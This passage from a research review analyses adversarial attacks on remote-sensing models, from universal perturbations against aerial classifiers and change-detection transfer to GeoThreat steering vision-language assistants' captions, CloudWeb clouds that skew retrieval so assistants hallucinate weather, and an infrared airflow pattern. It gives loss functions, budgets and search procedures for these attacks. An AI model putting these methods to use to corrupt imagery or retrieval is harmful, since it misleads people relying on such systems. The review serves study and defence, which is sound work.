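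where Ω is the current group, φ is the candidate, and each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. When the group has only one neuron, the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.005, so the search collects neurons that rise and fall together on ordinary photographs. Bai and colleagues chose mutual information partly because it can capture non-linear relationships, but under their normality assumption the formula depends only on linear ones.

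A correlated group probably helps the attacker because one pattern can raise all its members at once. A head may also have learned to associate their joint rise with something in the scene. The number twelve was chosen because it did the most damage in trials on ResNet18.

#### Results on UCM and AID

Bai and colleagues built the victim networks by freezing most layers of each and retraining only the last one, or the last three in the VGG networks. They trained one set on AID and another on UCM, which has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes. They computed ten patterns per network and added each pattern to every test image, so each figure below covers 10,500 attacked images for UCM or 50,000 for AID.

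| Dataset and victim | Clean accuracy | One neuron | Twelve random neurons | Twelve chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, ResNet18 | 93.24% | 18.28% | 11.81% | 11.49% |
| UCM, ResNet50 | 94.48% | 20.91% | 16.38% | 14.35% |
| UCM, VGG11 | 90.76% | 50.18% | 32.29% | 28.28% |
| UCM, VGG19 | 91.33% | 28.39% | 18.10% | 16.84% |
| AID, ResNet18 | 89.66% | 7.14% | 8.68% | 5.42% |
| AID, ResNet50 | 90.44% | 10.93% | 8.18% | 6.82% |
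| AID, VGG11 | 89.80% | 35.85% | 19.24% | 16.14% |
| AID, VGG19 | 87.40% | 24.42% | 11.21% | 8.93% |

The attack brought several victim models close to random guessing, which would score about 5 percent on UCM and 3 percent on AID. With twelve chosen neurons, accuracy on AID fell by an average of 80.0 points. The average drop on UCM was about 74.7 points. The paper gives 75.96 because it lists VGG19's drop as 79.49 points, but VGG19's accuracy fell from 91.33 to 16.84 percent, a drop of 74.49 points.

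Choosing neurons with the mutual-information search added only about two points to the average drop over choosing them at random. Attacking twelve random neurons already produced average drops of 72.8 points on UCM and 77.5 on AID, compared with 63.0 and 69.7 for a single neuron, so most of the improvement came from attacking more neurons.

#### Patterns from a different network

Bai and colleagues then tested each network's patterns on victims built from the other three networks and from two smaller convolutional networks, EfficientNet B0 and MobileNet V3. They report that the twelve-neuron attack lowered accuracy by an average of about 48 points on UCM and 60 on AID. Both averages are too high because they count the blank cells in the results table, where the surrogate and victim are the same network, as falls to zero accuracy. On UCM, for example, patterns from ResNet18 lowered accuracy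 by an average of 43.6 points across the five other victims, but the printed average is 51.89. Without the blanks, the overall averages are 39.4 points on UCM and 54.0 on AID.

Those losses are still large for an attacker who has guessed the wrong network, though they varied widely with the pairing of networks. On UCM, a pattern from ResNet50 lowered the ResNet18 victim's score by 59.88 points, while one from VGG11 lowered the MobileNet victim's by 21.03.

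The experiment tested only convolutional networks, with no transformers or geospatial foundation models. The victim models that shared the attacker's network kept its convolutional layers unchanged, which makes them easier to attack. Bai and colleagues also compared their attack only with variants of itself and reported no result for random noise of the same size. The closest thing to a control is the run that aimed at the neuron's ordinary mean, which left accuracy at 86.48 percent. This suggests that a pattern of this size does little harm unless it drives the neuron far from its usual range.

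### Attacks on change detection

Semantic change detection compares two aligned images from different dates and identifies the land cover before and after at every pixel that changed, such as cropland that became a building. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models for this task. Two were convolutional, two were transformers, and two used Mamba, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence.

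The models were trained and tested on four datasets of RGB images. HiUCD-Mini shows city scenes at 0.1 metres per pixel, JL1 shows cropland at 0.75 metres, SECOND shows city scenes at 0.5 to 3 metres, and LandsatSCD shows dryland at 30 metres.

Each model produces a land-cover map for each date and a map of where change occurred, then combines the three maps. The main attack raises the error in the combined result for both dates. It takes ten steps of projected gradient descent and computes new perturbations for each pair of images. It changes each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255, an eighth of the limit that Bai and colleagues used.

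Yu and colleagues measure success as the share of the model's F-score that the attack removes:

$$\text{success}=\frac{F_{\text{clean}}-F_{\text{attacked}}}{F_{\text{clean}}}$$

The F-score combines precision (the share of predicted changes that are correct) with recall (the share of real changes that the model detects). A changed pixel counts as correct only if the model also predicts the correct land cover.

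When the attacker had access to the victim model, the success rate ranged from 85.20 to 89.69 percent, with a mean of 88.11 percent. The average F-score of one model, CPGNet, fell from 75.15 to 8.15. The attacks mostly damaged the land-cover labels. A separate score for finding changed areas, regardless of land cover, fell by only 23 to 32 percent, so an attacked map can show change in roughly the right places but mislabel what was built or cleared there.

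An attacker can degrade the models' predictions by altering only one of the two images. Perturbing only the earlier image removed 60 to 73 percent of the score, and perturbing only the later one removed 53 to 70 percent. In both cases, predictions for the unaltered date also got worse, because the models combine information from both images. Someone who could tamper only with new imagery could therefore still corrupt a comparison with a clean archive.

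Random noise lowered the score by less than 0.1 percent on average. However, the noise typically changed pixel values by about half a level out of 255, while the attack could change them by up to 2, so the two were not compared at equal strength.

#### The transfer matrix

Yu and colleagues then tested each model's perturbations on the other five. The table gives the percentage of the F-score lost, averaged over the four datasets. Each row is a victim model, and each column is the surrogate used to generate the perturbations.

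| Victim | HRSCD4 | EGMSNet | BGSNet | CPGNet | ChangeMamba | FoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 (convolutional) | 85.36 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| EGMSNet (convolutional) | 0.62 | 89.62 | 1.94 | 3.42 | 2.92 | 2.76 |
| BGSNet (transformer) | 0.53 | 2.72 | 89.20 | 26.59 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| CPGNet (transformer) | 0.80 | 3.47 | 12.76 | 89.59 | 5.82 | 5.07 |
| ChangeMamba (Mamba) | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.55 | 7.29 | 89.69 | 11.54 |
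| FoBa (Mamba) | 0.59 | 3.35 | 3.05 | 6.18 | 10.34 | 85.20 |

Attacks computed on one model and tried on another cause an average loss of 4.43 percent. The largest loss is 26.59 percent, for attacks computed on CPGNet and tried on BGSNet, and the reverse direction gives 12.76 percent. Both models use the same encoder design, a transformer called PVTv2-B2. The two Mamba models, whose encoders are different sizes of one design, lose 10 to 12 percent to each other's attacks. The other 26 pairings average 2.8 percent.

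An average over four datasets understates how strong transfer can be in a single case. On SECOND, a perturbation of at most 2 levels computed on CPGNet removed 53.28 percent of BGSNet's score, while transfer between the same two models on LandsatSCD removed 8.21 percent.

The shared encoder is a plausible but unproven reason for that pair's high figures. The two models were trained separately, and Yu and colleagues do not report whether they started from the same pretrained weights. They also did not measure how similar the models' gradients were, and they present the pattern as an association within a small group of models.

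They also warn against treating weak transfer as protection, because they tried only the plain attack. Other attacks are designed to transfer better between models of overhead images. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) mixes local parts of images, and *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the perturbation the form of an atmospheric effect.

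### Why the results differ

Bai and colleagues report drops in percentage points, while Yu and colleagues report the share of the original score lost. The table below shows both sets of results as the share lost, calculated from the accuracies and success rates in the two papers. The figures for the aerial classifiers are for the twelve-neuron attack.

| Relation between surrogate and victim | UCM classifiers | AID classifiers | Change detection |
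|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder weights | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Same encoder design, separate training | Not tested | Not tested | 20% |
| Same family, different size | 62% | 77% | 11% |
| Different families | 38% | 57% | 3% |

Converting the two papers' results to one scale does not remove the gap, so their different ways of counting success do not explain it. When the attacker has the victim's encoder, the studies agree closely, at 81 to 90 percent. The gap appears only when the attacker has a different model: an attack on the aerial classifiers then keeps roughly half of its effect or more, while an attack on change detection loses nearly all of it.

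The difference in **budget** has the most direct evidence. Yu and colleagues show that 2 levels are more than enough for an attacker with the exact gradient. A perturbation computed on another model is only partly aligned with a direction that harms the victim model, so it must be larger to do the same damage. If an eighth of its effect carries over, raising the budget from 2 levels to 16 compensates, at least while the victim's response is roughly proportional to the perturbation's size. Mei and colleagues saw this pattern on AID, where small single-step perturbations barely transferred and larger ones did.

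But budget does not explain all the variation in transfer rates. Transfer between change-detection models ranged from 0.5 to 27 percent at a fixed budget of 2 levels, and transfer between UCM classifiers from different networks ranged from 22 to 64 percent at a fixed budget of 16.

Shared weights explain much of that variation. In both studies, attacks transfer best between models that share an encoder, less well between related models and worst between unrelated ones, the same order predicted for satellite models in the previous section. Shared weights do not explain why transfer between unrelated models differed so much between the two studies. A ResNet and a VGG network have no weights in common, yet patterns transferred between them did serious harm.

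Those two networks both learned from ImageNet's photographs and class labels, so they may respond to many of the same textures. Freezing most of their layers preserved those responses in the aerial classifiers. But shared training data does not guarantee that attacks transfer. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues trained all six models on the same images and labels, and in most pairs, attacks made against one model still transferred poorly to the other.

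Universal perturbations may transfer better than perturbations made for one image. A pattern that has to work on 5,000 photographs must use something the network responds to in almost any picture, and other networks may respond to it too. An attack on a single pair of images can instead exploit quirks of one model's response to that pair.

The evidence for this is indirect. In Lei and colleagues' targeted attacks, a pattern shared across images did much worse than perturbations made for each image, but those comparisons measured how well the attacks worked without isolating transfer to a different network. Pulfer and colleagues obtained much stronger transfer by randomly transforming parts of the image before computing each gradient, which also stops an attack from depending on one exact view of one image.

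Bai and colleagues attack only the encoder, while Yu and colleagues compute their gradient through the entire model, including the parts that compare the two dates and combine the three maps. These parts vary between models. For example, some subtract one date's features from the other's, while others join them. A perturbation tuned to one design may not work on another. An attack on the encoder alone might therefore transfer better between BGSNet and CPGNet than Yu and colleagues' attack, but they did not try one.

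Attacks could be harder to transfer to models that do dense prediction, which means labeling every pixel. A pattern repeated across an image has to change only one answer to fool a classifier, but it has to change thousands of separate pixel labels to lower a change-detection model's score much.

Yet dense tasks can still be vulnerable. The attacks on DINOv2 and SAM in the previous section badly damaged segmentation and road mapping. In *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024), perturbations computed on CLIP's image encoder often made object detectors detect people who were not there. The victim was closely linked to the surrogate in all three cases, so these results show that a dense task offers little protection when the encoders are related. Whether it offers more protection when they are unrelated remains open.

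If an attacker added the same universal pattern to images from two dates, a model that compares them by subtracting their features might cancel part of the pattern's effect. Yu and colleagues gave each image its own perturbation, so their results don't show whether this happens.

The perturbation budget and the attack design together seem the most likely cause of the gap, and how closely two networks are related seems to determine which pairs are most vulnerable. Two more experiments would test this. One would repeat the aerial-classifier attack with a limit of 2 levels. The other would attack only the encoders of the change-detection models, using one shared pattern and a limit of 16 levels. If the classifiers resisted patterns from unrelated networks and the change-detection models still resisted the attack, the budget would explain the first study's high figures, and the models or the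 task would have to explain the second study's low ones.

Until someone runs such tests, the 4 percent average is a poor estimate of the risk from a determined attacker, who can choose a larger budget and a better method. The 39- and 54-point figures are also poor estimates for satellite foundation models, because most of these are transformers and many were trained on different images with a different objective.

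### Encoders pretrained on overhead images

Encoders trained on red, green and blue overhead images are the obvious next targets. A search by name in December 2026 found no published adversarial attack on any of five prominent examples: SatMAE, Scale-MAE, RVSA (a transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of aerial images), the models trained on the SatlasPretrain dataset, and the satellite version of DINOv3 (Meta's successor to DINOv2). The search may have missed attacks described in other terms, and researchers may have attacked other encoders of this kind. *DARN* (2025) does include a one-step attack on a different kind of geospatial encoder, a frozen TerraMind, which takes multispectral and radar data.

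Papers with "robustness" in their titles do not always test adversarial attacks. *REOBench* (2025) tests models such as SatMAE and RVSA against natural corruption such as haze and sensor noise. *Evaluating the Robustness of Foundation Models for Satellite Imagery* compares eight models, including SatMAE and Scale-MAE, and its abstract focuses on how well they generalise across tasks and kinds of imagery.

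These encoders would probably not withstand a direct attack. AutoAttack defeated all 23 classifiers that Mei and colleagues tested, and projected gradient descent defeated all six change-detection models. Training a network to reconstruct hidden patches does not expose it to adversarial perturbations. Nobody has measured how large a perturbation budget the attack would need, how much fine-tuning would help, or whether perturbations from CLIP or an ImageNet network would transfer to these encoders.

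DINOv3 allows a controlled test of whether pretraining on overhead images protects an encoder from attacks computed on a web-image encoder. Meta trained 7-billion-parameter versions of the same design on web images and on satellite images, so an experimenter could compute perturbations on the web version and try them on the satellite version. Strong transfer would suggest that pretraining on overhead images gives little protection, while weak transfer would support the prediction that different training images lead to different weaknesses. The experimenter would also need a third encoder, trained on web images from a different random initialization, to measure how much transfer separate training alone prevents.

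The comparison matters in practice because the web version of DINOv3 is a strong option for overhead images. According to *DINOv3* (2025), it averaged 81.6 on six tasks from GEO-Bench, a collection of Earth-observation tests, while the satellite version averaged 81.1. Both encoders were frozen and used only the visible bands. *DINO Soars* (2026) notes that DINOv3 also outperformed established geospatial foundation models that had every available band, and uses the web version to build a system that labels regions of overhead images without any training on such images. This kind of system has no satellite-specific encoder, so an attacker would not need to transfer an attack from one encoder to another.

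## Experiments on vision-language models that read overhead imagery

GeoChat and TEOChat also use a general-purpose encoder, CLIP, so perturbations computed on CLIP should also work on them. Three papers from May to July 2026 tested attacks on such assistants and image-text models. One attack makes an assistant describe a scene the attacker chooses, another adds clouds to an image so that a system retrieves the wrong documents, and the third adds the same pattern to every infrared image. Each paper tested both remote-sensing and general-purpose models, so the results also offer evidence on whether training on overhead imagery makes a model harder to attack.

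### Making an assistant describe another scene

The attack in *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) alters an overhead image, such as one of a residential area, so that an assistant captions it as it would a target image, such as one of a car park. The attacker has no access to the assistant and so computes the gradients on five public CLIP image encoders of different sizes. This is a feature attack like those on general-purpose encoders, but it aims for the features of a chosen image and uses several surrogate models at once.

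The loss has one part for the whole image and one for selected patches:

$$L=\big(1-\cos(c,c^{t})\big)+\lambda\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(p_i,r_i)\Big)$$

Here *c* and *cᵗ* are the class tokens of the attacked image and the target image. Each *p* is a patch token from the attacked image, and each *r* is a reference built from the target's patch tokens. Fu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and average the loss over the five encoders.

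The patch term covers only the most important half of the patches. To rank them, the method multiplies the attention between tokens by a gradient, which measures how much a change in that attention would bring the two class tokens closer together. It combines these products across all layers and averages the resulting maps over the encoders. For an encoder that cuts a 224-pixel image into 14-pixel patches, the method keeps 128 of the 256 patches.

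Each reference is a weighted average of the target's patches, with the most weight on pairs that match closely in both directions. A patch of roof in the residential area can therefore move towards a row of parked cars anywhere in the target image, even if the two scenes don't line up.

The attack takes 300 steps. At each step, it shuffles blocks of the image at random, computes the gradient, adds it to a running total of earlier gradients, and moves every pixel value by one level. It can change each value by at most 16 levels out of 255. A value can reach that limit in 16 steps, so most of the steps refine the pattern.

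Fu and colleagues use a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the attacked image's caption is to the one the same assistant gives the target image. The attack succeeds if the score exceeds 0.5. They built 500 image pairs from UCM and SIRI-WHU, another set of aerial scenes, and ran the attack on each pair in both directions. Captions of the unaltered source images never passed the threshold.

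The table gives success rates in percent, first with SIRI-WHU images as targets and then with UCM images. LLaVA-1.5 is a general-purpose assistant, and the other attacks are earlier methods that Fu and colleagues ran under the same budget.

| Attack and surrogates | LLaVA-1.5 | GeoChat | TEOChat | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, ViT-L/14 only | 4.6 / 12.2 | 11.0 / 20.8 | 8.6 / 13.8 | 2.4 / 5.8 |
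| AttackVLM, ViT-H/14 only | 6.2 / 10.6 | 16.0 / 15.4 | 23.0 / 36.2 | 4.6 / 6.4 |
| AttackVLM, all five | 18.6 / 36.4 | 30.2 / 39.8 | 38.2 / 54.6 | 8.8 / 18.2 |
| FOA-Attack, all five | 23.8 / 44.4 | 37.4 / 48.4 | 53.4 / 61.4 | 15.2 / 24.8 |
| SSA-CWA, all five | 47.2 / 54.8 | 45.2 / 55.2 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 29.6 / 39.4 |
| GeoThreat, all five | 73.2 / 80.8 | 72.0 / 75.0 | 70.8 / 72.6 | 50.0 / 70.6 |

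GeoThreat also succeeded on 88.0 percent of pairs in each direction against InstructBLIP, and on 78.6 percent in one direction and 83.0 percent in the other against Qwen2.5-VL. Its success rate averaged 81.9 percent across the three general-purpose open models (InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5) and 72.6 percent across GeoChat and TEOChat. It also succeeded at least half the time against GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model with private weights.

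These are high rates for a targeted attack, but the patch term explains only about 11 points of the improvement over AttackVLM, an earlier method. The full attack succeeded on 73.2 percent of pairs with LLaVA-1.5. When Fu and colleagues removed the patch term and matched only the class tokens, it still succeeded on 61.8 percent. AttackVLM, which also matches whole-image embeddings, reached only 18.6 percent with the same five encoders. Something else in the procedure, which may be simple, explains the other 43 points or so.

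The random shuffling is the most likely explanation for GeoThreat's transfer, since random transformations also improved transfer in Pulfer and colleagues' tests. Fu and colleagues also attribute the strength of SSA-CWA, the strongest competing attack in nearly every column, to shuffling. However, they report no results for GeoThreat without shuffling.

### The CLIP encoder inside the assistants

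GeoChat closely resembles LLaVA-1.5. Kuckreja and colleagues used the same kind of CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, kept LLaVA's trained connector unchanged, and tuned only the language model, with LoRA. TEOChat also has a ViT-L/14, but Irvin and colleagues started from Video-LLaVA, a video assistant, and trained both the connector and the language model.

One of GeoThreat's five surrogates, ViT-L/14, is GeoChat's encoder or a near copy of it. An attack on GeoChat is therefore closer to grey-box than to the black-box setting that Fu and colleagues describe. The 72 and 75 percent success rates are evidence that an assistant inherits weaknesses from CLIP, but they give little evidence of how vulnerable an encoder pretrained separately on satellite images would be.

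Shared weights are not the whole explanation. If they were, ViT-L/14 should have been by far the best single surrogate for GeoChat. It was the best with targets from UCM, but the larger ViT-H/14 beat it with targets from SIRI-WHU.

GeoChat's design may explain why the match helped so little. The model enlarges each image to 504 pixels a side and cuts it into a 36 × 36 grid of 14-pixel patches, or 1,296 in total. Kuckreja and colleagues pass exactly 1,296 tokens to the connector, so the language model never receives the class token. AttackVLM's whole-image matching changes the patch tokens only indirectly. The enlargement also spreads each patch of a 224-pixel image over about five of GeoChat's patches, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the grid the attacker used to compute it.

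The ancestry explanation fits TEOChat less well. As the only surrogate, ViT-H/14 was more than twice as effective against TEOChat as ViT-L/14, even though TEOChat's own encoder is a ViT-L/14. Several groups have trained CLIP encoders with the ViT-L/14 design, so the surrogate and TEOChat's encoder may have different weights. Fu and colleagues do not compare the two encoders.

The attack also transfers between encoders that don't share pretrained weights. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder from scratch, and GeoThreat still steered it about four times in five. But part of that training used CLIP's objective of matching images to captions, so the encoders had learned a similar task. Prithvi and SatMAE learned to fill in missing patches, and these results don't show that they would fail the same way.

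Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with GeoChat isolates the effect of tuning better than the averages do, because the two models feed images to the language model in nearly the same way. GeoThreat steered GeoChat less often than LLaVA-1.5, by 1.2 percentage points in one direction and 5.8 in the other. With 500 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

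The order reverses with weaker attacks. Fu and colleagues ran eight earlier methods with all five surrogates, in both directions, and GeoChat was easier to steer than LLaVA-1.5 in 15 of the 16 comparisons, often by more than 10 points. A language model tuned on overhead scenes may describe a partly shifted embedding as another kind of overhead scene, while LLaVA-1.5 gives a vague description. The scoring may also contribute a little, because GeoChat started slightly closer to the threshold. Its captions of unrelated images had an average similarity of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.08 to 0.09 for LLaVA-1.5.

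Fu and colleagues also tried to force chosen labels on images from AID, using ten pairs of classes. They report that GeoChat and TEOChat were more vulnerable to this attack than the general-purpose assistants, whereas their captioning averages show the opposite. A targeted attack on labels can succeed only if the assistant recognises the target class. GeoChat was trained on 31,500 labelled scenes from RESISC45, which shares many classes with AID, so it may answer "port" when the attacked image's embedding resembles that of a port. A less specialised model might give a different wrong label, which does not count as a success.

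### Clouds that change what a system looks up

Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they retrieve documents before answering a question about an image. An image-text model embeds the image and compares the result with stored embeddings of texts such as captions, scene descriptions and disaster reports. The system then gives an assistant the image, the question and the texts with the highest cosine similarity to the image. If the system retrieves the wrong texts, the assistant can give a wrong answer that appears to be supported by evidence.

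Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, attack the retrieval step with a method called CloudWeb. It overlays haze and cloud on the query image so that the system retrieves texts about weather. For a clean image *x*, the altered image is

$$x'=(1-A)\big((1-\beta)x+\beta C\big)+A\,C$$

where *C* is the colour of the cloud, β is the strength of the haze over the whole image, and *A* is the opacity of the cloud at each pixel. Suppose a roof has a brightness of 80, the cloud has a brightness of 240 and the haze strength is 0.1. Haze raises the roof to 96, and a cloud of opacity 0.6 raises it to about 182. That is a change of 102 levels, more than six times GeoThreat's limit. CloudWeb does not try to be invisible. It tries to look like weather.

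The attacker adjusts only five cloud settings: severity, opacity, haze, edge softness, and a random seed for the texture. The objective rewards clouds that raise the image's similarity to weather texts and lower its similarity to texts about the real scene. A further term penalises any weather text whose cosine similarity to the image is not at least 0.02 higher than a scene text's, because the system retrieves a weather text only if it outranks the others. Two more terms favour smooth clouds that cover about 18 percent of the image.

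The search starts with eight random clouds. In each of eight rounds, it produces new clouds by mixing the settings of existing ones, keeps those that score better, and tries two small changes to the best. It tests 88 candidates per image in about 43 seconds on one graphics card.

This search uses no gradients, but it needs the retriever's image and text encoders to score every candidate. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker has offline access to both encoders and to suitable weather and scene texts, and can change only the image once the system is running. This assumption is reasonable for a system built on GeoRSCLIP or RemoteCLIP, which anyone can download. This kind of retrieval has no private head, so the attacker has the entire model that ranks the texts.

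Han and colleagues tested 700 queries, 100 from each of seven datasets. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one weather text among the top five results. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. The unoptimised clouds come from the same rendering method with fixed settings.

| Retriever | No cloud | Unoptimised cloud | Cloud optimised on this retriever | Cloud optimised on GeoRSCLIP |
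|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.71 | 16.43 | 43.29 | 43.29 |
| RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.86 | 6.43 | 8.57 | 18.14 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.86 | 9.71 | 12.86 | 23.29 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.86 | 22.14 | 39.29 | 32.86 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.43 | 11.29 | 19.86 | 26.86 |

RemoteCLIP's rate of 8.57 percent, the lowest of the four retrievers, understates its vulnerability to this kind of cloud. Clouds made for GeoRSCLIP worked better on RemoteCLIP than clouds made for RemoteCLIP itself (last column), so its true rate is at least 18.14 percent. Transferred clouds also worked better on two of the other three retrievers. Han and colleagues describe this transfer as a loss of strength, which is true only of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. An attacker who optimises against the victim should do at least as well as one who optimises against another model, so the search, which tried only 88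 candidates per image, must have missed better clouds.

Retrieving a weather text also may not be a mistake, since it correctly describes the cloud in the altered image. The unoptimised clouds help separate this ordinary effect from the adversarial one. Optimisation added 27 points on GeoRSCLIP and 17 on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but only 2 to 9 on the other three models. Even so, weather texts replace texts about the scene, so a user who asked about buildings would lose useful evidence.

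A change in retrieval results does not by itself show an attack. Ordinary blur changed the top-ranked text for 94 percent of GeoRSCLIP's queries but put a weather text in the top five for only 0.86 percent. Captions of aerial scenes are often similar, so small shifts in the embedding can reorder them.

The results also depended on the archive. When Han and colleagues reused the same clouds on a smaller archive of 10,000 texts, the rate for GeoRSCLIP fell to 19.43 percent, from 41.14 percent on the full archive in this rerun, and no other retriever exceeded 5 percent. A small archive is less likely to hold a weather text close enough to the altered image. The results also varied with the kind of image. Weather texts reached GeoRSCLIP's top five for 83 percent of queries on a set of low-resolution scenes, compared with 20 percent on questions about UCM images.

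The clouds survived JPEG compression, resizing and mild blur with little loss, as one would expect of a large, smooth pattern. Their realism is less certain. Han and colleagues showed one altered image to 30 people, and 21 judged the cloud artificial. Given the same question, 19 of 37 vision-language models also labeled it artificial.

#### From the retrieved text to the answer

To test whether wrong texts led to wrong answers, Han and colleagues ran six assistants, including GeoChat, on the 303 of the 700 queries for which the attack on GeoRSCLIP had put a weather text in the top five. Qwen2.5-VL was the most affected, with unsupported weather content in 61.39 percent of its answers, compared with 30.03 percent for LLaVA-1.5.

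Both figures cover only 303 of the 700 queries, so neither is the attack's success rate from start to finish. If the other 397 had produced no such answers, the rates over all 700 would be about 27 and 13 percent. The selection could also lower the figures, because it includes any queries where the weather text ranked fourth or fifth, and the assistants received only the top three texts.

The scoring makes the cause harder to identify. A language model compared each answer with the answer and texts for the clean image and marked any new mention of weather as a hallucination, even though the assistant also received the image with the cloud in it. GeoChat, for example, gave a fair description of one altered scene as farmland with crossroads and clouds over it.

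Other changes were clearly harmful. When asked how many buildings were in one scene, Qwen2.5-VL described many buildings in the clean image and none in the clouded one.

Random clouds that rarely caused weather texts to be retrieved give a rough idea of how much the image alone contributes. With these clouds, 4.29 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers and 17.82 percent of InstructBLIP's contained unsupported mentions of weather, compared with 30.03 and 38.28 percent under CloudWeb. The texts therefore probably account for most of the effect on LLaVA-1.5 and a smaller share of the effect on InstructBLIP. Testing the clean image with the weather texts, and the clouded image with the original texts, would separate the two influences more clearly.

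### One pattern for infrared images

*AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) targets thermal infrared images, in which brightness represents heat given off by the scene. Like Bai and colleagues' attack on aerial classifiers, it adds one universal pattern, but it shapes that pattern to resemble the mixing of warm and cool air.

The pattern starts from a fixed picture of airflow. The attacker reshapes it with a grid of 32 by 32 adjustable numbers, which the method enlarges and blurs, and one more number for overall strength. That makes 1,025 numbers in all, although the paper gives the total as 325. The surrogate is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, which Su and colleagues fine-tuned on 48,616 infrared images with captions. Over 800 steps, the attack reduces

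$$L=8\cdot\frac{p_{\text{attacked}}}{p_{\text{clean}}}+\big(1-\text{correlation with the airflow picture}\big)$$

where *p* is the probability that the surrogate assigns to its original answer, averaged over a batch of images. The first term makes the surrogate abandon that answer, and the second keeps the pattern looking like air.

The airflow pattern's perturbation budget is 100 levels out of 255, compared with 16 for GeoThreat, but the pattern comes near that limit only in a few places. Its average change is about 3.4 levels, while a perturbation that used GeoThreat's full budget everywhere would average 16. Comparing the two attacks by their maximum change alone would therefore be misleading. With a limit of 20 levels, the airflow pattern changed 12.9 percent of predictions.

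At the full budget, the pattern changed the predicted scene for an average of 48.5 percent of 9,720 images across five CLIP models. Excluding the surrogate, which is one of the five, the average is 47.1 percent. The table compares the pattern with stripe noise, which imitates a common sensor fault and doesn't involve a surrogate.

| Victim | Airflow pattern | Stripe noise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 (the surrogate) | 54.2% | 39.5% |
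| GeoRSCLIP ViT-B/32 | 51.7% | 37.8% |
| RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.6% | 41.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.3% | 28.2% |

In the airflow column, damage is greatest for the surrogate, followed by its two remote-sensing descendants and then the models with other weights, as shared ancestry would suggest. But the stripes also damaged ViT-L/14 less than any other model, so it seems more robust in general, and its low airflow figure need not reflect poor transfer.

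Only a small part of the effect appears to depend on the surrogate. In tests on a smaller set of images, the full attack changed 47.9 percent of predictions. Two variants that relied mainly on the airflow shape and omitted the term targeting the surrogate's answer changed 38.5 and 39.5 percent. So about four-fifths of the changes came from laying a smooth, air-like pattern over the image, and the adversarial optimisation added about 9 percentage points.

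The success rate also counts every change of label, including those from a wrong label to the right one and those between near-synonyms such as "grey river" and "river". Su and colleagues say they measure stability, not accuracy. They also report that the pattern changed the closest of 1,000 captions for 94.4 to 98.8 percent of images. The caption result shows little, because ordinary blur had nearly the same effect on GeoRSCLIP in Han and colleagues' tests.

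#### Effects on assistants

Su and colleagues then added the same pattern to 1,000 images and gave them to six assistants, including two remote-sensing models, GeoChat and H2RSVLM. The table gives the percentage of scenes each assistant named correctly, with simulated air turbulence as the comparison.

| Assistant | Clean | Airflow pattern | Simulated turbulence | Share of accuracy lost to airflow |
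|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.24 | 21.83 | 21.59 | 38% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.66 | 14.63 | 16.59 | 38% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.54 | 16.22 | 16.71 | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.46 | 16.22 | 14.39 | 24% |
| GeoChat | 24.27 | 19.39 | 19.76 | 20% |
| H2RSVLM | 24.27 | 20.37 | 18.78 | 16% |

The two remote-sensing assistants lost the smallest share of their accuracy, but even on clean images none of the six models identified more than about a third of the scenes correctly. Turbulence that was not optimised against any model harmed three of the six more than the airflow pattern did. However, the turbulence changed the images more on average, so the airflow pattern did similar damage with less distortion. The models' recognition of individual objects barely declined, perhaps because a faint, smooth pattern leaves sharp edges intact.

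Su and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at describing infrared features rose under attack, from 86.59 to 94.43 percent, and they conclude that the model misidentified the airflow pattern as real signs of heat. The rise is weak evidence for this, because accuracy also rose to about 94 percent under all four comparison disturbances, including stripes and sensor drift. The question also listed the features to mention, such as bright structures and high contrast, so a model that repeated the list would score well whatever the image contained.

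It is uncertain how far these results apply to thermal sensors. The images come from five general collections, including RSICD and RS5M, that consist largely of ordinary colour pictures. Su and colleagues kept only samples whose file names or metadata indicated infrared, which they call "infrared-style". They tested the pattern only by editing image files, and nobody has tried to produce it with real heat.

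### Whether remote-sensing training made models harder to attack

Fu and colleagues and Su and colleagues both suggest that remote-sensing models are more vulnerable than general-purpose ones. The best way to check this is to compare each remote-sensing model with the general-purpose model it is derived from. In the table, a higher figure always means a more successful attack or a larger loss. Where an assistant has two figures, the targets were SIRI-WHU images for the first and UCM images for the second.

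| Test | General-purpose model | Remote-sensing model |
|---|---|---|
| GeoThreat captions | LLaVA-1.5: 73.2 / 80.8 | GeoChat: 72.0 / 75.0 |
| FOA-Attack captions | LLaVA-1.5: 23.8 / 44.4 | GeoChat: 37.4 / 48.4 |
| Scene accuracy lost to airflow pattern | LLaVA-1.5: 24 | GeoChat: 20 |
| Unoptimised clouds | CLIP ViT-B/32: 9.71 | RemoteCLIP: 6.43; GeoRSCLIP: 16.43 |
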